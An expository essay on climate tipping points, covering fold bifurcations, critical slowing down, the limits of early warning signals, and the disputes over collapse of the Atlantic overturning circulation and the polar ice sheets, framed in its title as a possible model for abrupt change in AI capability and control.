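# Climate tipping points as a model for abrupt change in AI capability and control

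## What a tipping point is and how it could announce itself

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change in conditions moves a system into a different state, with feedback inside the system driving most of the change. Climate scientists use the term for ice sheets, forests and ocean currents that may hold fairly steady under decades of warming and then shift. They have a mathematical theory of such shifts, a list of the parts of the Earth that may undergo them, and some statistical signals that may give warning. People also use the term in artificial intelligence, where it can mean a sudden jump in what AI systems can do or the moment when people lose control of them. The question is whether the climate theory and its signals can help anticipate such events in AI, or whether "tipping point" is only a figure of speech there.

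### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics of tipping points is older than the phrase. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics to Henri Poincaré's work on bifurcations in the late nineteenth century. A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in a parameter makes a system behave in a qualitatively different way. Ecologists applied the idea in the 1970s to lakes and other ecosystems that can settle into more than one stable state. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase to observations of abrupt social change.

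In 2008 Timothy Lenton and colleagues formally defined climate tipping points and introduced the term "tipping element" for a large part of the Earth system that may have one. As Fang and colleagues restate the definition, a system has a tipping point if there is a critical value of some driver, such as warming, and passing it by a small step changes a chosen feature of the system by at least a set amount within a set time. This definition doesn't require the change to involve feedback or be irreversible. Abrams and colleagues reserve "tipping point" for changes with a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and some persistence afterwards, and call anything less an important transition.

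### A ball in a valley

Feedback occurs when a change in a system has effects that alter the change itself. Damping feedback shrinks the original change and reinforcing feedback adds to it, though reinforcing feedback alone does not make a tipping point. Abrams and colleagues measure the strength of feedback by the loop gain, g, which is the number of further units of change that one unit produces after passing once round the loop. In their example of Arctic sea ice, one degree of regional warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and the darker water that replaces it absorbs enough sunlight to add another 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. If we treat this as a gain of 0.3 to 0.5, each addition is smaller than the last, and the warming levels off at a total of between 1.4 and 2 degrees. The change keeps itself going only when g reaches 1.

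The usual picture is a ball in a valley. The ball's position represents the state variable, the quantity that describes the system. The valley floor is the stable state, since a ball nudged up the side rolls back. On one side of the valley is a ridge, and beyond it the ground falls away. As the driver advances, it makes the valley shallower and moves the ridge toward the floor, until the two meet and the valley disappears. Mathematicians call that meeting a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

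One short equation contains all of this:

dx/dt = m − x²

Here x is the state, and m is the margin that remains before the threshold. A driver such as warming reduces m. The state stops changing where x² equals m, at x = √m and x = −√m. Just above √m the right-hand side is negative and x falls back, and just below it the right-hand side is positive and x rises, so √m is the valley floor. At −√m the signs are reversed and any small departure grows, so −√m is the ridge. The valley floor and the ridge are 2√m apart, and they meet when m reaches zero. Once m is negative, the right-hand side is negative everywhere and x falls without limit. The step in m that pushes the system past the threshold can be as small as the steps before it.

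This equation describes the drop but not where the system settles afterwards, which requires a second valley. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation with two valleys. Without its noise and time-scale terms, it is dx/dt = x − x³/3 − μ, where a rising μ is the driver. At μ = 0, the floor of the upper valley lies at about 1.73. As μ rises slowly, the floor sinks, reaching exactly 1 when μ = 2/3. At that point the upper valley vanishes and x drops to about −2, the floor of the lower valley.

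If we now turn the driver back to just under 2/3, the ball stays where it is because its valley still exists. The valley lasts until μ falls to −2/3, when the system jumps back up. This need to push the driver back well past the original threshold is called hysteresis. For example, fertiliser washing off the land can turn a clear lake murky with algae, and Abrams and colleagues note that clearing it usually means cutting the nutrients far below the level at which it turned murky.

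In a real system, m combines several conditions. The Amazon rainforest has no single critical percentage of deforestation, because the figure depends on temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire. Abrams and colleagues describe a forest that might survive losing half its trees under one combination of these conditions but collapse after losing a fifth under another.

### Slowing down before the drop

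As a system nears a fold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and this slowing appears before the system tips. If a nudge moves the ball a small distance e from the valley floor, then x = √m + e, and the equation gives de/dt = m − (√m + e)² = −2√m·e − e². For a small nudge, e² is negligible, so de/dt ≈ −2√m·e and the displacement dies away exponentially at a recovery rate k = 2√m. This rate falls to zero as the margin m does, an effect called critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009), the review that did most to set out the idea for many fields, credits the general result to a 1984 paper by C. Wissel. The result holds for any continuous model approaching a fold.

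Researchers can't push an ocean out of equilibrium and time its return, but weather and other disturbances push it constantly, and the recovery rate k affects the resulting fluctuations. Suppose random shocks of strength s arrive all the time. In a short interval dt, they add s²·dt to the variance of e, while recovery removes 2k·dt times the existing variance. The two balance when the variance equals s²/(2k). The recovery rate also determines the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before. A fraction exp(−kd) of any deviation survives after a time d, and the shocks that arrive in between are independent of it, so the autocorrelation between readings a time d apart is exp(−kd).

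With readings one time unit apart, the numbers run as follows.

| Margin m | Stable state √m | Recovery rate k | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 s² |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 s² |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5 s² |

Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are the two standard early warning signals. In the table, the variance has only doubled by the second row, when three quarters of the margin has gone, and the fivefold rise comes in the last quarter. Slowing down tends to begin far from the threshold, as Scheffer and colleagues say, but an analyst with a short and noisy record may not see it until late.

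By then the system may already have crossed the ridge. The formulas assume that the fluctuations are small compared with the distance to the ridge. With shocks of strength s = 0.1, the typical fluctuation in the top row is 0.05 and the ridge is 2 away. In the bottom row the fluctuation is about 0.16 and the ridge is only 0.2 away, so an ordinary run of shocks toward the ridge would push the ball over it before m reached zero. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, call this a "race against the clock" because the observer has to gather enough data to see the slowing before a chance shock pushes the system over the ridge.

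Experimenters have produced critical slowing down in lasers and in nerve cells. Scheffer and colleagues show it in a simulated population under harvest, where raising the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6 increases the correlation between successive readings (autocorrelation) from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091. They also report an earlier study that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the ancient climate shifts it analysed. It is harder to establish whether these signals are reliable in today's ocean.

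### Tipping by loss of stability, by noise and by rate

In the case described so far, a system tips because its stable state disappears. Systems can also tip in other ways, and *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard classification of them.

In noise-induced tipping, the valley stays the same, and one or more chance shocks throw the ball over the ridge. In rate-induced tipping, the valley keeps its shape but moves. The ball lags behind the valley floor, and if the valley slides fast enough, the ridge catches up with it. Ashwin and colleagues show this with the fold equation. If the whole landscape slides at a steady speed r, and y is the ball's position measured from the centre of the moving landscape, the equation becomes dy/dt = m − r − y². The speed is subtracted from the margin m, so when r exceeds m, the ball cannot keep up from any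 position, even though the valley remains as deep as ever.

They then take a simple model of the Earth's temperature, which balances incoming sunlight against outgoing heat, and make it tip in all three ways. Slowly dimming the sunlight removes the warm state. Random shocks knock the system out of the warm state even though every setting is fixed. In the third case, tipping depends on how fast the settings change. They shift the two settings for how strongly the planet reflects sunlight from one pair of values to another, and the warm state remains stable throughout. With a rate parameter of 0.18 per year, the temperature wobbles and recovers. At 0.19, along the same path, it runs away from the warm state.

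Variance and autocorrelation can signal a loss of stability because both are indirect measurements of k, the recovery rate. But k may not change before tipping caused by a rare shock or by a valley that slides without changing shape. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) therefore leave noise-induced and rate-induced tipping out of their discussion in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, on the ground that the signals cannot anticipate either. That is a sound working rule, but it is slightly too strong for rate-induced tipping. In the sliding fold, the recovery rate around the lagging position is 2√(m − r), so if the sliding speed gradually increased, the ball's recovery would slow in the usual way. Ashwin and colleagues expect the familiar methods to work in such steady cases, but leave open whether they work in more complicated ones.

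Real shifts often combine the mechanisms. As a valley grows shallower, a system is more likely to leave it by chance, as in the bottom row of the table. Other signs of this kind of escape can include flickering, in which the system crosses into the other valley and back before it leaves for good, and lopsided fluctuations, which occur as the system lingers on the side near the ridge.

*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) stresses that slower recovery and easier escape are different things to measure. It compares two experimental settings. From the first to the second, the recovery time of a warm state roughly doubles, while the distance from that state to the boundary halves. The same changes occur between the top two rows of the table. How long a ball survives random shocks depends largely on the height of the ridge above the valley floor, which is (4/3)m√m in the fold equation. That height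 falls eightfold between those rows, so a single number for "closeness to tipping" would hide how differently these measures change.

### Abrupt, self-sustaining, irreversible, unpredictable

In everyday use, the phrase implies all four of these properties. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the framing oversimplifies very different dynamics and leads people to confuse temperature targets, which are policy, with properties of the climate. Part of the remedy is to consider the four properties separately, because a system can have some without the others.

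A change is abrupt when the response is large for the size of the push, even if it happens slowly. An ice sheet may take millennia to collapse, which is very slow compared with a human life but abrupt compared with the time the ice sheet took to form. An abrupt change also doesn't need a threshold. Scheffer and colleagues point out that a system that responds in proportion to external conditions will jump if those conditions jump, and that a smooth response can be so steep over a narrow range that it looks like a break.

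A change is self-sustaining if it continues after the push stops, which requires a loop gain of at least 1. A self-sustaining change can still be reversible. For example, when a microphone is held too close to its loudspeaker, a howl starts suddenly and sustains itself, but it stops as soon as someone turns the volume down.

Irreversibility comes in degrees. A lost ice sheet is effectively gone for people now living, a murky lake can be cleared at great expense, and the users of a communication platform can agree to leave it. Lock-in can also arise without a sudden break. Abrams and colleagues judge that smartphones spread through network feedback and became hard to give up, but without the sharp threshold of a tipping point. Arctic summer sea ice has a reinforcing feedback, yet it follows global temperature almost linearly, and Rietkerk and colleagues class its loss as potentially reversible.

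Whether tipping is predictable depends on what observers know. In the fold equation, tipping occurs at exactly m = 0, so anyone who could measure m would see it coming. With noise-induced tipping, an observer could have a perfect map of the valley and the ridge and still not know when the system will tip.

### Five conditions for a warning

The early warning signals have a fair chance of working when five conditions hold. These conditions are scattered through the literature, and the same five apply to each of the nine cases, from the Atlantic circulation to human oversight of AI.

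1. Someone can measure the state variable frequently.
2. The system has a stable state and returns to it after small shocks.
3. The driver changes more slowly than the system recovers.
4. The noise, and the method of measurement, stay the same over time.
5. The change comes through loss of stability.

The first condition depends on measuring the right variable. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen study what happens when the measured quantity mixes the part of the system that is losing stability with an unrelated part that fluctuates steadily. The signal is still present in principle, but it appears late. Adding a steady, unrelated variance of 10 s² to each row of the table turns the tenfold rise from top to bottom into a 22 percent rise, from 10.25 to 12.5 s². Measurement frequency matters because variance and autocorrelation are both averages over many readings, and a rise in autocorrelation in particular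 may take a long record to establish.

A stable state can be hard to distinguish from a long, slow transition to a different state, as Rietkerk and colleagues warn. Analysts usually subtract the trend from a series and study the residuals. That makes sense if the residuals are departures from a stable state that is itself moving slowly. But a quantity that simply grows may have no stable state, in which case its residuals carry no information about recovery.

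The third condition has been quantified. Clarke and colleagues simulated their two-valley system with the driver changing at many different speeds. For each speed, they compared thousands of runs heading for the threshold with runs in which the driver stayed constant, to test how well a rising trend in variance or autocorrelation distinguished the two. The result depended on the ratio of the system's own response time to the time over which the driver changes. The signals had skill when this ratio was below about 0.1, but did little better than chance above it. With a badly chosen averaging window, the limit could fall below 0.01. If the driver's time scale is 50 years, their rough estimates of the ratio for six tipping elements are all at or above the 0.1 limit, with the Amazon at 1 to 4.

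An observer can partly get around this problem by comparing many places at one moment instead of following one series through time. In the same simulations, this method kept some skill up to a ratio of about 1. It works only if the places are loosely connected, like patches of forest, because places that all move together provide little more information than a single place.

Steady noise matters because the variance, s²/(2k), also rises when shocks grow stronger. Shocks that grow 40 percent stronger roughly double it with no change in k. Autocorrelation, exp(−kd), does not depend on s, so a rise in both signals is better evidence than a rise in one. But both can rise even when nothing is losing stability. Rietkerk and colleagues generated artificial series of this kind and varied only how the data were recorded. Variance rose when readings became denser over time, and autocorrelation rose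 when each value averaged a growing number of series. Both rose together, with high statistical significance, when a series with a trend was recorded only above a certain level.

The fifth condition is the hardest to check from the signals alone, because slowing down also occurs before changes that involve no tipping point. Rietkerk and colleagues ran a simple model of ocean salinity twice. It tipped when the reinforcing feedback was strong and changed smoothly and reversibly when the feedback was weak, but variance and autocorrelation rose significantly both times. Evidence that a threshold exists therefore has to come from elsewhere, above all from knowledge of the feedback and its strength. Even where there is a threshold, a rising signal does not indicate how close it is or when the system will reach it. A flat signal is not reassuring either, since Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that a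 system can be close to a threshold while the particular measurements being taken barely change.

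## The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, is a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface of the Atlantic and returns cold water south at depth. In 2023 two researchers used the warning signals to estimate when the AMOC would collapse. The resulting dispute raised most of the problems behind the five conditions. It is now about whether the circulation has a fixed threshold at all.

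### How the circulation works and how it could stop

The water that flows north is warm and salty. *Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements* describes how this water cools on the way, becomes dense enough to sink, and forms a deep layer that flows back south. Oceanographers measure the flow in sverdrups (Sv), and one sverdrup is a million cubic metres per second. A shutdown could lower temperatures and rainfall across much of the northern hemisphere, with severe consequences for farming.

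The sinking depends on salt, because salty water is denser than fresh water at the same temperature. The circulation carries this salt north. If rain or melting ice dilutes the surface of the northern Atlantic, less water sinks and the current slows. Less salt then arrives from the south, so the surface becomes even fresher. Oceanographers call this loop the salt-advection feedback, where "advection" means transport by a current.

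In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel reduced the problem to two connected boxes of water, one tropical and one polar. In a scaled version with a fixed temperature difference between the boxes, the flow is q = 1 − s, where s is the salinity difference that opposes it. Fresh water entering the polar box raises s at a rate f, and the flow lowers s by mixing the boxes:

ds/dt = f − q·s

In a steady state, the freshwater input f and the flow q satisfy f = q(1 − q). With no added fresh water, the flow is 1. It weakens gradually as f rises, to 0.8 at f = 0.16 and 0.5 at f = 0.25. Beyond that, no northward flow can sustain itself, and the circulation drops abruptly to a weak flow in the opposite direction. The recovery rate, k = √(1 − 4f), reaches zero at f = 0.25, so this is a fold that critical slowing down should precede.

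It is less certain whether the real ocean has such a fold. Rietkerk and colleagues point out that tipping is common in simple models of the AMOC and rare in the most complex ones, perhaps because stabilising processes that the simple models omit outweigh the feedback. The complex models may also be too stable. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, a June 2026 paper, reports that researchers have now produced abrupt and irreversible weakening at every level of model complexity by adding fresh water in idealised experiments. None of the latest models in the last assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) showed an abrupt collapse this century, but the IPCC had less confidence in that finding than it had in earlier assessments.

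### Reading a warning from sea temperatures

Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004. To estimate its earlier strength, researchers use a "fingerprint", a quantity with a longer record that should rise and fall with the circulation. They usually use the surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic south of Greenland. When the circulation brings less heat, this region should cool relative to the rest of the ocean.

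Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, found significant warning signals in eight such indices, drawn from temperature and salinity records across the Atlantic. Ordinary autocorrelation can rise because the shocks have become more persistent, so Boers used the restoring rate λ instead. This is estimated by regressing each change in the series on the level just before it, with a correction for shocks whose persistence varies. It is close to −1 if the system recovers from a shock within one time step, and it rises toward zero as recovery slows. Boers concluded that the AMOC may have moved close to a critical transition over the past century, but gave no date for the transition. In *Major Atlantic ocean current system might be approaching critical threshold*, a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate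 Impact Research (PIK), Boers said that scientists urgently needed to reconcile their models with these observations to find out how close the threshold was.

In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated a date for the collapse. They took monthly temperatures of the subpolar gyre from 1870 to 2020 and removed the seasonal cycle. Because the region also warms with the rest of the planet, they subtracted twice the global average sea surface warming. They chose the factor of two because it gave the best match to another reconstruction of the circulation, which shows a loss of 3 Sv between 1957 and 2004.

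Their model is the fold equation with random shocks. The margin m stays constant until some starting year and then shrinks linearly to zero. They needed to know only that the driver moved steadily, not what it was. With a starting year of 1924, the model fitted the data well. Variance and autocorrelation, calculated in 50-year windows, rose above their early range around 1970 and stayed above it.

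They then estimated the date in two ways. The first was to calculate the margin m from the signals. For the fold equation, the variance V equals s²/(4√m), so m = (s²/(4V))². They calculated m for each window and extended the downward line to zero, which gave 2057. The second method, maximum likelihood, finds the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. It gave 2065, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. They obtained the interval by simulating the fitted model 1,000 times and repeating the estimate on each simulated series.

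That interval accounts for random variation within the model but not for the chance that the model is wrong. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge this, and add that the collapse could be partial or that a fast-changing driver could bring it on sooner. Their robustness check shows that the estimate depends heavily on how the fingerprint is defined. Subtracting three times the global warming hardly changes the estimate (2068), but subtracting it once, as earlier researchers had done, moves the estimate to 2123 and the interval to 2075–2288.

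Even if the model is right, the useful period for a warning is short. In simulations with a 50-year window, an increase in variance becomes reliably detectable about 60 years before the threshold. By about 20 years before the threshold, a chance shock is likely to tip the system within the time one window covers.

### How far the date moves

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, including Boers, replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024) that nobody can extract a date from these data. One can consistently accept that the signals show the AMOC losing stability and still reject the date, because a date requires extra assumptions about how the system behaves and what will drive it in future.

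They first applied the maximum likelihood method to 10,000 artificial series from a system that cannot tip. The system has one stable state, a drifting average and shocks that gradually become more persistent. The correct answer is "never", but the method produced a finite date every time because it assumes a threshold exists. Extrapolating the autocorrelation gave "never" in only about a quarter of cases, and extrapolating Boers's λ did so in about half. Half is the best that extrapolation can do for a system whose stability is constant, since random error tilts the estimated trend upward half the time.

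They then tried series that did come from a fold. Maximum likelihood did well when all its assumptions held. Its dates were too early when the shocks became more persistent over time, and too late when measurement error shrank, as it does when instruments improve. A driver that slowed down also biased the result, which matters because the date depends on future emissions. The logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, which largely determines its warming effect, has risen in a nearly straight line since 1850. Ben-Yami and colleagues find that it would stay on that line only under an extreme scenario with no climate policy and a fast-growing fossil fuel economy.

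Finally, they applied the method to the AMOC with other fingerprints and data sets. Even assuming that the AMOC is heading for a fold, the estimated tipping dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. That range covers about 6,000 years, compared with 72 for the original interval, so the estimated date provides very little information. The weaker claim that the circulation has been losing stability is a separate matter.

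### Warning signals without a tipping point

Rietkerk and colleagues question that weaker claim too. In their simple salinity model of the AMOC, they found the same signals before a tipping point and before a smooth change, and Boers's λ also rose significantly in both runs. The correction in λ protects against changing noise, but it doesn't help distinguish a tipping point from a smooth change.

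Stommel's model helps explain why. Each small increase in fresh water reduces the flow by 1/k times that amount, where k is the recovery rate. The flow is therefore more sensitive when it recovers more slowly, and the same holds in any one-variable model where the driver adds to the rate of change. If the response steepens without ever reaching a point of collapse, recovery still slows and the warning signals still rise. The signals can therefore show that the circulation is becoming more sensitive without showing that it is about to collapse.

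Changes in the data can also produce the signals. In the artificial series by Rietkerk and colleagues, denser readings and wider averaging each raised one signal and lowered the other, so requiring both to rise would catch either mistake. But changes within some real records can raise both at once. The ocean data set EN4.2.1 fills its gaps with the average for 1971–2000. The early decades have the most gaps, so they look artificially calm, and both signals can increase as real readings replace the filler. The way sea temperature is measured has also changed, from sailors' buckets to more accurate buoys.

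A single event can have a similar effect. Rietkerk and colleagues examined a climate simulation for the years 1120 to 1270, which include the huge eruption of the Samalas volcano in Indonesia in 1257. Autocorrelation rose significantly across 20 percent of the Earth's surface and variance across 24 percent. Neighbouring places share the same weather and give false alarms together, so false alarms can cover more than 5 percent of the surface even in a test at the 5 percent level. They calculate that signals in that period would have to cover 30 percent of the surface to be significant overall.

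They compare the usual reading of the signals to a mistake about car alarms. A break-in will probably set off a car alarm, but it doesn't follow that an alarm probably means a break-in, since passing trucks set alarms off too. To interpret a signal, we also need to know how often it occurs without a tipping point and how likely a tipping point was to begin with.

Their worked example uses a moderate upward trend that would pass a standard significance test. In their simple AMOC model, a trend of that size was about five times as likely before a smooth change as before a tipping point, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.191 for tipping. If experts had already thought a smooth change twice as likely as tipping, the odds of tipping would fall from 0.5 to 0.191 × 0.5 = 0.0955. The apparent warning would therefore lower the probability of tipping from 33 percent to about 9 percent. Someone who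 misread the significance test could have announced a 95 percent chance of collapse from the same trend. The inputs are arbitrary, and the result is not an estimate for the real AMOC.

Testing early warning signals only on past collapses can overstate their reliability, as Boettiger and Hastings (2012) show in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a critical level. Conditions never changed, so no population was losing stability, but 266 of them collapsed by chance. Boettiger and Hastings then examined only those 266, in the period just before each collapse. Many showed rising variance and autocorrelation, and these trends were more common among them than in populations in general.

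This happens because a population near its stable size tends to return there. One that escapes must do so quickly, through a run of losses in the same direction, which shows up as high variance and autocorrelation. Anyone who collects historical collapses and checks the data before each one for warning signals will pick up these runs. The eight ancient climate shifts in the earlier study that Scheffer and colleagues cite are open to this objection, because the researchers chose them as known shifts. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching fold to each of the 266 series. It raised no false alarms, though they don't claim that this approach is immune to the problem. The safest remedy is to repeat an experiment many times and count the cases that don't collapse, which nobody can do with the Atlantic.

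### What 61 experts agreed on

In June 2026, 61 researchers from oceanography, climate science, the study of past climates and the mathematics of dynamical systems met to discuss the AMOC. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they broadly agreed that the statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in real-world use. Their reasons were that the signals risk false positives and mean too little without a physical understanding of the system.

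They also broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the planet warms, although the rate is uncertain. The record of direct measurements, about 20 years long, is too short to separate a human-caused decline from natural variation. They judged the evidence for a complete AMOC collapse in the distant past to be weaker than scientists once thought, though the circulation's strength and structure almost certainly changed. The weaker evidence for a collapse removes some of the support for a second stable state.

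The most contentious question was whether the AMOC has weakened since about 1850. Much of the disagreement concerns the use of subpolar Atlantic temperatures as a fingerprint of the AMOC. The participants accepted that these temperatures have some connection with the AMOC, but winds, clouds and air pollution also affect them, and the connection may change over time. The literature is just as divided. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reach opposite conclusions.

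The participants also disagreed about whether the AMOC can or will tip under realistic warming. Most experiments that make it collapse add fresh water to the North Atlantic, often far faster than Greenland's ice could melt. MacGilchrist and colleagues recommend testing for tipping with rising carbon dioxide instead. A warmer atmosphere takes less heat from the ocean, so the surface water stays lighter. This may be a more likely cause of change than meltwater.

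### Collapse by speed

Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra ran an experiment of this kind in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026). They used the Community Earth System Model, a full climate model in which fresh water alone causes a collapse only at about 0.5 Sv, some 65 times Greenland's present melt rate. They consider the model too stable, so they added a constant 0.45 Sv of fresh water to correct for this. They then raised carbon dioxide linearly from its pre-industrial level of 285 parts per million (ppm) to about four times that level, at three different speeds.

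| Rise in CO2 per year | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | No collapse, with warming reaching 5.5°C |
| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | Collapse begins at 2.02°C |
| 5.0 ppm | 175 years | Collapse begins at 1.99°C |

Carbon dioxide in the real atmosphere rose by an average of 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025. In the slow run, the AMOC continued for centuries after warming passed 2°C, but someone who saw only the two faster runs would conclude that it has a threshold at that temperature.

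The results differ because the deep ocean takes time to adjust to warming at the surface. Water sinks only if it is at least as dense as the water below. Under slow warming, surface and deep water become less dense at the same pace, so sinking continues. Stabilising changes also have time to build up. More evaporation makes the Atlantic saltier, and as sea ice retreats, more water is exposed to cold air and less fresh water comes from melting ice. After about 800 years, the circulation had strengthened by 3 Sv because water had begun to sink in the Labrador Sea, where ice had previously prevented it. In the faster runs, the surface becomes less dense before the deep water can adjust. Sinking weakens, fresh water accumulates, and the salt feedback dominates.

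Van Westen and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with five boxes of water. If the flow of fresh water stays fixed, enough warming removes the strong state, however slowly it happens. If each degree of ocean warming reduces the inflow of fresh water by 0.04 Sv, the strong state still exists after 5°C of atmospheric warming over the northern Atlantic. The circulation reaches that state if the air warms by 0.01°C a year, but at 0.05°C a year it collapses first.

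This makes a single temperature threshold hard to interpret. The best-known estimate for the AMOC is 4°C of global warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C. If van Westen and colleagues are right, the temperature at which collapse begins depends on the path of warming, and there may be no fixed threshold within the warming they examined. The range may therefore not describe uncertainty about one number. Limiting the speed of warming would then matter as well as limiting the total. People have also proposed speed limits for AI progress.

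The evidence comes from one main model with one run at each speed, and the result depends heavily on how much fresh water is added. Under an intermediate emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with 0.45 Sv of added fresh water but recovered with 0.18 Sv. Van Westen and colleagues avoid calling the collapse a tipping point because they have not shown that the weak state would last indefinitely. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) raises the same doubt about simulated collapses in general, which may be long temporary responses rather than shifts between two stable states.

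### The search for better signals

Some researchers look for physical signs of a collapse instead of statistical ones. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the standard signals before a simulated collapse depended on which years they analysed. They proposed tracking how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. This is a measure of the salt feedback, and it reached a minimum before the simulated collapse. Reconstructions of the present ocean suggested to them that the AMOC was on its way to tipping. But the 2026 experiments limit this measure's use, because it is valid only when the ocean is close to equilibrium, and the ocean isn't close to equilibrium under rapid warming.

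*Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a more visible sign. In a detailed ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward movement there since 1993. The simulation slowly increased the fresh water entering the ocean, so it doesn't show whether the jump would also precede a collapse under rapid warming.

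Another approach is deep learning. Since systems near a threshold behave alike in some respects, a neural network might learn the pattern from plentiful artificial data and then recognise it in scarce real data. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* describes a network trained only on a simple simulation of magnets changing state, which often beat the standard indicators on climate examples. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) is more cautious about the field as a whole, noting that networks detect tipping points in artificial data but that researchers have scarcely tested them on real data. A network is also not trained to tell tipping from smooth changes with rising warning signals unless its training set includes such changes.

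*Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to give early warning of rate-induced tipping. Koopman methods describe a system through many functions of its measurements, such as its values over the past 20 years. If the functions are chosen well, a linear rule approximately predicts their next values, and a few patterns account for most of the movement. The warning indicator is the residual, which is the difference between the actual next values and those predicted from these few patterns.

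To handle rate-induced tipping, Nathaniel and colleagues add the driver to the set of measurements. If e is the distance between the system and its moving stable state, then approximately

e(next step) = J·e + d + noise

Here J is recovery, which shrinks the existing distance, and d is how far the stable state has moved in one step. Critical slowing down is a change in J. A fast driver can make d too large for recovery to offset without changing J, and this can show up in the residual.

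They tested the method on ten simulations with a NASA climate model, all under the same emissions scenario. The circulation stayed fairly strong in eight and became much weaker in two. When they used the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait as the driver, the residual rose markedly around the year 2150 in the two weakening runs and stayed small in the others. Autocorrelation did not rise consistently. The test included only two collapses, and the result depended on choosing an informative driver. A bigger obstacle is that the residual is hard to interpret without comparison runs that don't tip, and no such runs exist for the real Atlantic.

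The AMOC also lies outside Clarke and colleagues' limits for the standard warning signals. They estimate that it responds over 15 to 300 years, while its driver changes over 50 years. The ratio is therefore between 0.3 and 6, above the limit of about 0.1. Comparing many places is unlikely to help, because an ocean circulation moves too much as a single body. They conclude that neither approach gives skilful warnings for a system that is both rapidly driven and tightly connected, and that such systems may need different methods.

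The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency partly funded that work. It runs an £81 million programme called Forecasting Tipping Points, whose 27 teams aim to combine physics and AI to detect early signs of tipping. In *Using energy-hungry AI to detect climate tipping points is a paradox*, Sathuluri and Tedesco (2025) object that the computing adds to the emissions that cause the problem and that the money would do more good if spent on preventing tipping. They want such systems to operate within a fixed carbon budget. They don't compare the programme's energy use with the value of a warning, so their objection is mainly about priorities.

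### The circulation against the five conditions

The AMOC meets the first condition only in part. Scientists now measure it directly and often, but the direct record is short, and the longer record relies on a disputed fingerprint. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) suggests how long a record might need to be. In a full climate model with slowly increasing fresh water, the signals gave up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

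The second condition, a stable state that the system returns to, is plausible for the past but doubtful under present warming, because that state is itself changing and the ocean may be falling further behind it. The third condition fails on Clarke and colleagues' estimates, and the faster runs by van Westen and colleagues show the kind of collapse that can result. The fourth fails for the historical record because the coverage and quality of measurements have changed so much since 1870, although statistical corrections can partly account for these changes.

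The fifth condition remains unresolved. In models, added fresh water can make the AMOC lose stability, but rising carbon dioxide may cause a collapse because it rises too quickly, and chance may determine whether the circulation collapses when it is close to the boundary. A rise in variance or autocorrelation is therefore a reason to study the circulation more closely, but it cannot be used to predict when a collapse would occur. The absence of such a rise would be poor evidence of safety, since the kind of collapse that now looks possible can happen without it.

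## The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets

An ice sheet that has passed its tipping point may take thousands of years to disappear, and for centuries its decline could look like ordinary melting. Greenland holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 7 metres, and West Antarctica enough for about 5. PIK's *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing* puts current global warming at 1.3 to 1.4°C above pre-industrial levels, which may be close to or already past the threshold for both ice sheets.

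### How ice loss sustains itself

The surface of the Greenland ice sheet is cold partly because it is high. Air cools by roughly 6°C per kilometre of height, so when melting lowers the surface by 100 metres, the air there is about 0.6°C warmer. The surface then melts faster and sinks further, which glaciologists call the melt-elevation feedback. Melting also darkens the surface, which then absorbs more sunlight.

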